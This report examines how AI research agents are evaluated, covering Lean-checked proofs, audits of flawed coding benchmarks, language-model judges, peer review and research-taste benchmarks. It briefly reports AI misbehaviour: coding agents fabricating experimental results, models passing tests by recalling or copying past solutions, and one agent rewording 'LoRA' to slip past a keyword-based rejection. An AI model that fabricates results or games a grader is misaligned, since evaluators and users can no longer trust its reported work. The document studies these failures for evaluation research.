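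Later results widened the gap between checking a proof and understanding it. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had developed with Claude. The Lean code is about 17 million lines long, and no person yet fully understands the argument. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative, named after Lean's mathematical library, and the organization that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

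On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger result, for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. This result is less certain because its proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared.

### Human guidance behind the proofs

OpenAI's own account of the Navier–Stokes search describes a lot of human guidance. After hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, the company's researchers decided to try the open ones. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. They also set easier problems, including one about fluids without friction.

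When agents solved the frictionless problem, the researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to it and gave them the frictionless solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents produced the ideas, but people made important decisions about where to direct the effort and when to change course. Describing the result only as AI solving the problem in 88 hours would omit this human direction.

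It would also leave out years of earlier work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a solution from an infinite sequence of layers, each smooth on its own. Combining the layers produced infinite speed but made the outside force too irregular to satisfy the prize problem, so the remaining task was to keep the force smooth. Both OpenAI's team and the rival team of Alpöge and Buckmaster relied heavily on this approach, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The main text of OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa.

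Buckmaster's statement also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to work he and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before its release. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders can't settle the question by checking the proof, because its validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

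Similar complaints followed the ten results from August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. OpenAI had originally said that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

A theorem that builds on earlier work can be just as new, and human mathematicians build on earlier work all the time. But to judge what AI can do alone, readers need to know which ideas and decisions came from people. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof is clearer about this. He says that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude supplied key steps and "far outpaced" him. The proof is strong evidence of Claude's mathematical ability, but it doesn't show that Claude would have chosen that approach itself.

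### Fields without a quick check

People had also stated all of these problems precisely and decided that they were worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Litt, who says that working out what the crucial lemmas (intermediate results) should say is often much harder than proving them. An agent that produces a long proof may have to find such lemmas, choose among approaches and abandon those that fail. Unsolved problems therefore test far more of research than an exam does, even when people choose the problems.

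Lean still shows immediately whether a finished proof works, a check that most researchers lack. This makes it safe to try many times. If 100 attempts all reach a false conclusion and each has a 5% chance of looking convincing, a researcher without a reliable check would expect about five false discoveries, whereas Lean would reject all 100. Running thousands of agents at once is therefore a much better strategy for proving theorems than for deciding whether a drug works, because checking a drug may take a clinical trial.

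Parts of mathematics are also hard to check automatically. Some benchmarks ask for a concrete object, such as a network with an unusual property, and use a program to test it. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the 50 such problems in its FrontierMath: Open Problems set have no solution of the required form. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems because the checking programs couldn't reliably identify correct solutions.

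Human referees can judge proofs that are difficult to write in Lean. For the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but never published. Four AI systems wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and a pool of 30 experts reviewed the 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. The referees could also assess novelty and clarity, which Lean can't do, but their judgments were partly subjective, and the organizers would need to repeat the review for every new system.

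## How grading raises or lowers the score

Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, but most graders make mistakes in both directions. Suppose an agent really succeeds on a share *q* of tasks. If the grader rejects a share *r* of its correct work and accepts a share *a* of its failures, then

score = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

Suppose a hypothetical grader rejects 20% of correct work and accepts 10% of failures. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would score 76.5%, which is too low, and one that succeeds 5% of the time would score 13.5%, which is too high. About 70% of the weaker agent's passes would be failures that the grader wrongly accepted. Wrongful rejections therefore matter most on benchmarks that agents have nearly mastered, and wrongful acceptances matter most where success is rare.

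### Test programs

A test program is cheap and fast, and it applies the same standard to every model. But programmers usually write tests to check one particular solution, and the tests may reject other correct ones. To find out how often this happens in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model:

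- In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool show the types of a program's variables. The hidden tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description reports a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests check all three.
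- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could solve them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, barely above the 80.9% that the best model had reached by then. But a model that has seen the original code can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

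OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of all the problems were flawed, partly because maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project's code) had accepted a fix for every one. OpenAI's count puts the share at 16% or more. The two figures may conflict because OpenAI and Epoch AI distinguished hard problems from unfair ones differently.

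After this audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents examined them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. In another, five engineers reviewed each task separately, and 249 were judged broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

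Some of these flaws raise scores, such as weak tests that can pass an incomplete fix. Such passes seem to have been common. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged all but 482 tasks broken. Even if the model solved all 482, at least 105 of its passes came from broken tasks. Weak tests were the engineers' most common complaint for only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of those passes came from tasks with some other main flaw, such as a requirement missing from the instructions. The model may have guessed the requirement or learned it elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

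### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

Tests also leave out much of what maintainers look for before they merge a change (add it to the project's official code). In *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the hidden tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then examined 15 of its patches (proposed code changes) and found none ready to merge.

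Four of the 15 patches passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks took the original programmers. These are rough estimates by reviewers who didn't maintain the projects and knew that an agent had written the code.

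A larger comparison by METR (2026) fixed both problems. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 problems. They also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets 50%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 35 points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Almost a third of the raw gap therefore reflects strictness or inconsistency that affects human code too. On the adjusted scale, maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The 68% figure comes from 47 patches and has a standard error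 of about seven points, which METR's margins of error don't include.

The maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to not fixing the reported fault. Poor style matters a lot in a library that many people maintain, but much less in a script that a researcher runs once. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how often code that passes the tests is wrong.

METR also doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after review. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models might do better. The gap appeared to widen by about 10 points a year, but the evidence was weak, and the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had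 been the best at their release.

In METR's study, the maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. Two differences between the studies could explain why this result seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. OpenAI had picked the problems where failures were most common. It also checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR checked whether they had rejected one. An unfair test doesn't lower a model's score if the model's patch was wrong anyway.

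The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments might also come from how developers train models. Many now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. METR suggests that this could make models better at work that a program can score than at other work. If so, scores from test programs would be an especially poor guide to how well models do open-ended research.

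Maintainers' approval is also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes by coding agents that were meant to make programs faster and that maintainers had merged. In speed tests, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. Of 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests couldn't show whether the change had worked.

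*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged changes by agents with 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that wrote the faulty change made the fix in most cases, so the extra errors may not have taken much of people's time. The errors still show that maintainers approve some faulty work, and do so more often when an agent wrote it.

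### Language models as judges

Benchmark builders often use a language model to score work that no program can score. MLR-Bench, which Chen and colleagues released in 2025, does this for 201 research topics from machine-learning workshops. Language models follow rubrics to score both the separate stages of a project and the complete manuscript, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found that coding agents often fabricated experimental results. A fabricated table can look just like a real one, so a judge that sees only the manuscript is unlikely to notice. A judge that also sees code and data can still be too generous, as when AstaBench's invented projects scored 39.2%.

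A full record of the run would help, but developers often don't release one. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. Also, only 38% reported any method for checking that a finding was new. A benchmark's organizers can make up for missing records by keeping the logs themselves or, like PaperBenchX, rerunning the agent's code from scratch, but neither step shows whether the finding is new.

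How closely a language model agrees with specialists depends on what it has to judge. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two judges agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If both answer "yes" half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so judges who agree 89% of the time have a kappa of 0.78. Barnett used a language model to decide whether one code change fixed an earlier one. The model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.78 compared to 0.77.

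But the question was narrow, and the evidence was in the code. The SWE-Bench Pro audit needed broader judgment, and agreement was lower. Where the agents had flagged a type of flaw, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. Independent agreement might have been lower, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. The largest disagreement was over weak tests, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers named these as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

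There is less evidence on whole research results. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry system, who found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work. Current models are much stronger, so this is weak evidence about them. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers raised many of the objections the human specialists later made. But both papers were bad, and the AI reviewers accepted no drafts. A reviewer that rejected everything would have matched the specialists' verdicts just as well, so a fair test also needs papers that specialists consider good.

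### Blind peer review

Some developers have sent AI-written papers to scientific conferences, where reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. This works for open-ended research because reviewers don't need an answer key, and the anonymity prevents them from marking a paper down because of its author.

Yamada and colleagues (2025) used this approach for AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI that generates an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. They submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that ACL 2025, a leading language-processing conference, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi into the main proceedings. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare Zochi's manuscript,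 review it internally and respond to the conference's reviewers. Zochi's acceptance is more impressive because workshops usually have a lower bar than main conferences, but people also had more chances to improve its paper.

A single peer-review decision is weak evidence because reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

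These two figures are consistent because conferences reject most papers. Suppose two committees review the same 100 papers, each accepts 24, and 12 papers are on both lists. They disagree on only 24 of the 100 papers, but each committee rejects half of the papers the other accepts. Committees choosing at random would have only about six papers in common, so the reviews contain some information. Kappa in this example is about 0.34, far below the 0.78 in Barnett's narrow task.

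Reviewers also miss errors. NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. As submissions have grown, conferences have relied on automated matching to assign papers, which often go to reviewers who don't know the subject well. A reviewer with a few hours may not notice that a result is wrong, and is even less likely to notice that the experiment was never run.

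Selective reporting makes these errors more misleading. Generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets in is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If a much better system, whose papers each have a 50% chance of acceptance, submitted only one paper, it would be less likely than the weak system to have a success to announce.

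AI Scientist-v2's developers disclosed that they had submitted three manuscripts. One acceptance in three attempts shows that the system can produce a paper that passes workshop review, but its true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Disagreement between committees can also make AI research look worse than it is. If half of a conference's accepted papers would fail a second review, one rejection doesn't show that an AI-written paper is below the conference's standard. A more informative trial would submit a number of papers announced in advance and report every decision, but it would add to the load on reviewers, who already have too many papers.

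### Specialists

Specialists can examine a result in more depth than a conference reviewer. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified the materials in its samples. A grader that only counted the reported compounds would have missed any errors in identifying them.

This kind of review takes a lot of skilled labor. OpenAI's first audit had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems, for a total of at least 828 reviews. The second required 1,430 reviews for the 286 flagged tasks. Those were mostly small coding problems, whereas a whole research project can take days to review, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers.

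Specialists are not always consistent either. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. But they rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to ready, so many of the rejections were probably over details. When a grader must answer yes or no, a small disagreement about quality can produce the opposite result. A rating of how much work remains would lose less information, although a developer might still want to know whether the code is usable.

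Specialists also often know that an AI system did the work, and this can affect their judgment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked programmers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, code changes that had passed a project's automatic checks. For every type of change, more respondents rated the AI version below the human version than above it. For added tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 higher. For changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, 146 rated it lower and 21 higher. The study found no evidence that the penalty depended on a reviewer's experience.

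*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), another survey, found that its 239 practitioners were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written code when they remained uncertain about it. Both surveys recorded what people said they would do, but some maintainers have acted this way. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes some who closed a proposed change with no explanation except that it looked AI-generated, and others who refused to review AI-written code on principle.

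Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Barnett's results suggest that merged changes by agents do need fixing more often, so knowing who wrote a change gives a reviewer useful information about its likely quality, and a reviewer with limited time may be right to use it. A benchmark grader, however, has to decide whether this particular piece of work is good. Marking it down because other AI-written work was bad would make the score too low.

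METR's maintainers rejected many agent patches without being told who had written them, so bias against agents doesn't explain all of the rejections. The maintainers might have recognized some of the human patches, but mixing human and agent patches made bias less likely.

Blinding is harder for a whole research project. Graders may recognize an agent's paper by its style, and specialists who have worked on the same question may prefer their own approach. A fair comparison would also need papers by people who had worked on the question under similar limits. Several research teams would have to spend days or weeks on a problem that others had already solved, which is far more work than having a maintainer review a few old patches.

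## Choosing what to investigate

Researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running before they know the results. This judgment is often called *research taste*, but the term covers at least three abilities:

- producing ideas that are worth testing
- predicting how an experiment will turn out
- ranking several options, so that limited time and money go to the best ones

Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a researcher might have excellent ideas mixed in with poor ones and be unable to tell them apart. Another might predict results accurately but propose only experiments whose results are obvious.

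### Ideas before and after execution

In an initial study, 49 researchers in language processing and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas for new ways of prompting language models. The ideas had to be feasible within three months. Without knowing which ideas came from the agent, 79 reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the researchers'.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas worked by randomly assigning one to each of 43 other researchers, again without revealing its source. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the results. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the 43 ideas, before and after execution.

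| | Human ideas (19), before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas (24), before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. The final differences could easily be due to chance, since there were only 43 projects. The evidence that the AI ideas lost more in execution is much stronger, because their scores fell significantly more on every measure. The study therefore shows that the AI advantage disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better. Poorer execution of the AI ideas is unlikely to explain their larger drop, because reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to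 the idea.

### Why a judgment on paper can mislead

Reviewers of a proposal often have to assume that the method will work. One reviewer thought an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After the experiments were run, reviewers could see whether the method beat simpler ones. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned when reading only the proposals.

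Some AI ideas also included impractical experiments. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. Researchers made similar substitutions in six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. The AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

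How the agent selected its ideas may have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A tournament without experiments favors ideas that seem promising before they are tested. If the ranking missed the same flaws that the reviewers missed, the winning ideas would be especially likely to disappoint.

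Judging proposals is hard for people too. The reviewers' scores before execution were mostly weakly correlated with the scores afterwards, and the human ideas scored only 3.97 overall after execution. The study covers only one kind of research and a model from 2024, so it provides little evidence about how good current models' ideas are.

### How rTaste works

A more recent test, rTaste, covers all three abilities. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, ran six models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

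1. The model receives a recent language-processing paper and its code, and can search the literature. The seven papers were all from August or September 2026, so few follow-up studies existed for it to copy.
2. It proposes five small experiments. Each plan includes a hypothesis, a method and a numerical threshold for the result.
3. Before anything runs, it gives the probability that each result will pass its threshold and ranks the five experiments by how worthwhile they are.
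4. Two language models search for earlier work that already answers the same questions.
5. A separate agent attempts every experiment, including those ranked last. It has one graphics processor for at most 45 minutes, and its code then runs again on a fresh machine.
6. Three language models audit each result. They judge whether the experiment followed its plan and whether the evidence is valid, and rate its research value from 0 to 3.
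7. Three language models also review how each experiment relates to the paper and how many of ten researchers would have thought of it.

Each model did this twice per paper, once alone and once as a team with two proposers, a critic and a lead. One of the 84 runs produced nothing because the provider refused the requests. The other 83 had five experiments each, for a total of 415, and all but three of these produced a result.

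### Producing, predicting and ranking

The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments (47%) sound, valuable and new. About three in five experiments from the four larger models met all three criteria, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. Experiments that went beyond the paper in a way that was not obvious met all three criteria more often (73 of 126, or 58%) than the others did (42%).

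Most of the ideas were close to the paper. About 66% of the experiments built on it, 24% checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. Different models also produced the same ideas. For one paper, all eight runs by the larger models began with the same check of a mathematical argument in the appendix.

Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the result passed its threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the result passes and 0.49 if it fails. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that always used the pass rate from the other papers. But a fresh instance of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, did about as well, so the agents' extra reading gave them no measurable advantage.

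Predicting whether a result will pass a threshold also differs from predicting what an experiment will show. For example, four runs tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three had a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed, but the reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Some plans also had stricter thresholds because they required the edge of a confidence interval to pass, and a forecaster could exploit this without knowing any science. Based on the published counts, knowing only the type of threshold would improve the Brier score by roughly 0.01, so the threshold type explains only a small part of the agents' gain of 0.048.

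The evidence that agents can rank experiments is the weakest. The experiment an agent ranked first was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of runs, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. But the agent's ranking did only 3 percentage points better than always picking the experiment it had written first, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15.

This doesn't prove that the agents lack judgment, because they might write their best idea first. In 47% of runs, the first choice was also the first experiment written. However, agents tended to write obvious experiments first, and the auditors also ranked obvious experiments higher, so the match between them may reflect a shared preference for the obvious. The agents' first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

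Better ranking could make a big difference. If each of five experiments had an independent 47% chance of being sound, valuable and new, at least one would qualify in

1 − 0.53⁵ ≈ 96%

of sets. An agent that could always identify the best one would then succeed about twice as often as one that picked at random. The real benefit would be smaller because the good experiments are concentrated in the larger models' sets.

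The agents may have put little effort into ranking because every experiment would run anyway. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own experiments. TasteVal, a benchmark Jaffe and Sherburn released the same month, does make the choice of experiments matter. It measures how efficiently a model's experiments reach an expert's score, but people set the task and the metric.

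### How far to trust rTaste

The results come from seven papers in one field. Experiments had to fit within 45 minutes and use models with at most 8 billion parameters, which ruled out ideas that needed a long training run. Each run was done only once, and no human researchers did the same task for comparison. A first choice that matches the auditors' favorite 38% of the time might therefore be poor or quite good by human standards.

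Language models also made all the quality judgments, and two of the three auditors were models that Kanke tested. The auditors weren't told which model had proposed each experiment. In a small check, another model inserted errors into copies of ten experiments, and the auditors caught eight without flagging any of the originals.

On real experiments, the auditors agreed moderately about research value (kappa between 0.56 and 0.69) but poorly about whether an experiment had followed its plan (0.09 to 0.32). Of the two models that searched for earlier work, one found close matches for 28 experiments and the other for 117. The figure of 194 could therefore change considerably with different judges. An experiment can also easily count as new when the paper is only weeks old, because even an obvious follow-up may not have been published yet.

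### Choosing the next step after a result

In rTaste, the agents make all their choices before seeing any results. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tests whether agents can choose what to do next as evidence comes in. The benchmark turns 30 neuroscience papers into trees of questions, studies and results. For a paper on how ketamine relieves depression-like behavior in mice, an agent might first propose finding out which brain cells the drug activates. If this is close enough to one of the paper's questions, the agent designs a study, and the benchmark then shows the agent the paper's study and result. The agent must then decide whether to repeat the study, explore another question or draw a conclusion.

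This benchmark tests whether an agent can pick a useful next question and tell when it has enough evidence. GPT-5 did best, but explored only about 35% of the papers' questions. Agents can't get permanently stuck, because a hint reveals the next step after several failed proposals, so they must have stopped early or run out of turns. A program compares the meaning of each proposal with that of the paper's questions, so it can reject a good idea that the paper didn't pursue. The score therefore partly measures how well agents guess the paper's questions.

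InquiTree sometimes shows the agent a false result to see whether it asks to repeat the study. When Cui showed models the false results separately and asked whether they were valid, many identified about half. They sometimes caught fewer during a project, which Cui attributes to the difficulty of keeping track of a long project. The separate test may also have been easier because it told the models to look for errors, a point Abram makes about reviewing papers. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better both separately and during a project.

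AARRI-Bench, from *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), tests smaller judgments with 82 short tasks that human researchers find easy but agents often get wrong. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in a simple harness, passed 68.3%. In one task, a team has tried five combinations of settings for a program that classifies the sentiment of sentences. The agent reads the logs and recommends whether to keep adjusting the settings or try another approach, and the correct answer is to stop adjusting them.

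This tests whether an agent can recognize a dead end, but the instructions already mention stopping as an option. An agent that always recommended stopping would also get the main decision right. Stopping too soon is also a mistake, and agents in the shadow evaluations rejected some hypotheses prematurely. A fairer test would include similar logs where the team should continue.

Another task requires at least seven research proposals, and an agent fails if it returns to a rejected type of idea, even in different words. An automated advisor identifies each idea's type by keywords. It rejected one agent's proposal to use a variant of LoRA, a method for adapting a model by training small add-ons. The agent noticed that the word "LoRA" had triggered the rejection, proposed the same variant without using the word, and passed the task.

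The grading can also be too strict. When a supervisor in another task asked for a false result, one agent refused, left the data unchanged and explained that the change would be scientific misconduct. The agent failed because its reply contained none of the expected phrases, such as "cannot" or "will not". Wang and colleagues avoided using language models as judges to make the scores reproducible, and they acknowledge that matching text made the grading less robust.

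## Whole research projects judged by specialists

Tests of single decisions don't show whether an agent can take a project from a question to a finished paper. Researchers have therefore given agents questions with no published answer and relied on specialists to define a good answer or judge the results. In mid-2026, Kirgis and colleagues ran shadow evaluations on two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the agents' work. A few months later, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 135 papers from nine agents for *Into the Unknown*, and a language model graded them against conditions that scientists had set.

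### Two questions from unpublished papers

The two papers in the shadow evaluations were submissions to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. Neither was public, so the agents couldn't have memorized the findings or looked them up.

The first question was about *personas*, stable patterns in how a language model behaves, such as being cautious or cheerful. The agent had to find out whether it could split personas into separate traits, measure those traits, and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). It also had to test whether the traits affected a behavior it hadn't trained the model for.

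The second was about TabPFN, a model that reads table rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows, without training on that particular table. If a hospital used it to predict which patients will need to return, and then started admitting a different kind of patient, the predictions might get worse and nobody would know until the outcomes arrived. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use something specific to this type of model.

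Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPU credits, and full access to a virtual machine and the web. An agent could delegate work to subagents, which are other instances of the model. It could also have its drafts reviewed by three outside AI tools and by a subagent that saw only the finished PDF.

People intervened three times during the runs. They worked around a bug in the harness, extended the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked for clearer writing because the first versions were inscrutable. None of this gave the agents a research idea, but people did decide that the work should continue after both agents had handed in papers that their own reviewers rated "Weak Reject".

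David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute led the review of the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto led the review of the TabPFN paper. They used NeurIPS's own scales:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
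| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Africa objected to how the agent chose and measured the traits it studied. It picked five by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and mainly measured each one by counting words typical of that trait. But the agent had trained the models on text typical of the trait, so the count could rise even if a model had only picked up some vocabulary.

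### The TabPFN run from start to finish

The agent began with signals from inside the model, such as how much attention it gives to the rows with known answers. Nguyen thought these were reasonable first ideas, similar to his own team's. The agent tested six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It kept exploring into the second day, but committed to a negative result about 40 hours earlier than planned.

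The agent spent the middle of the run mostly on engineering and revision. Four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the problem. It then sent its first draft to the AI reviewers and revised it over ten rounds of review, each ending in a "Weak Reject". At one point, a test on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error, so the finding stood.

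It stopped 3.5 hours before the original deadline. After the extension, it submitted a final draft with two hours left and 59% of its model budget unspent. Its last self-review was another "Weak Reject".

The first of the paper's three main claims was that no alarm can detect a change in the relationship between the inputs and the answers if the inputs themselves look the same. This is true almost by definition, because the alarm sees only the inputs. The second was that signals from inside the model offer no advantage over simpler methods. Nguyen agreed from his own experience that the particular signals tested don't work, but he called the broader claim "a huge leap" because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every signal would fail. The agent's individual results were therefore probably right, but it was wrong to generalize from them.

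The third claim was that a simple alarm based on the model's predictions beats two published methods. The agent had shown this only for artificial changes in the data, and it had written its own version of one of those methods although the original code was public. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen also couldn't tell which alarm the paper meant, because the main text and an appendix described different tests. One was identical to an existing method, and the other was part of a different existing method.

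The agent's own reviewer had also raised the main objection, that negative results for six hand-designed statistics can't establish that there is no advantage. The agent responded by qualifying its claims, when it could have looked for a seventh signal or built a stronger test of the first six.

### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of both runs and found five recurring problems:

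- The agents misjudged what a good paper needs. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and their own reviewers mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to work that the specialists rejected outright.
- They answered criticism with caveats. When a review attacked the design of an experiment, they usually narrowed the claim and left the design alone. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded each one.
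- They didn't start again. They reran experiments and added checks, but never abandoned a whole approach. They could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but they rarely did.
- They managed time and money badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
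- They lost track of instructions. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and only one agent used its single credit for the best outside review tool.

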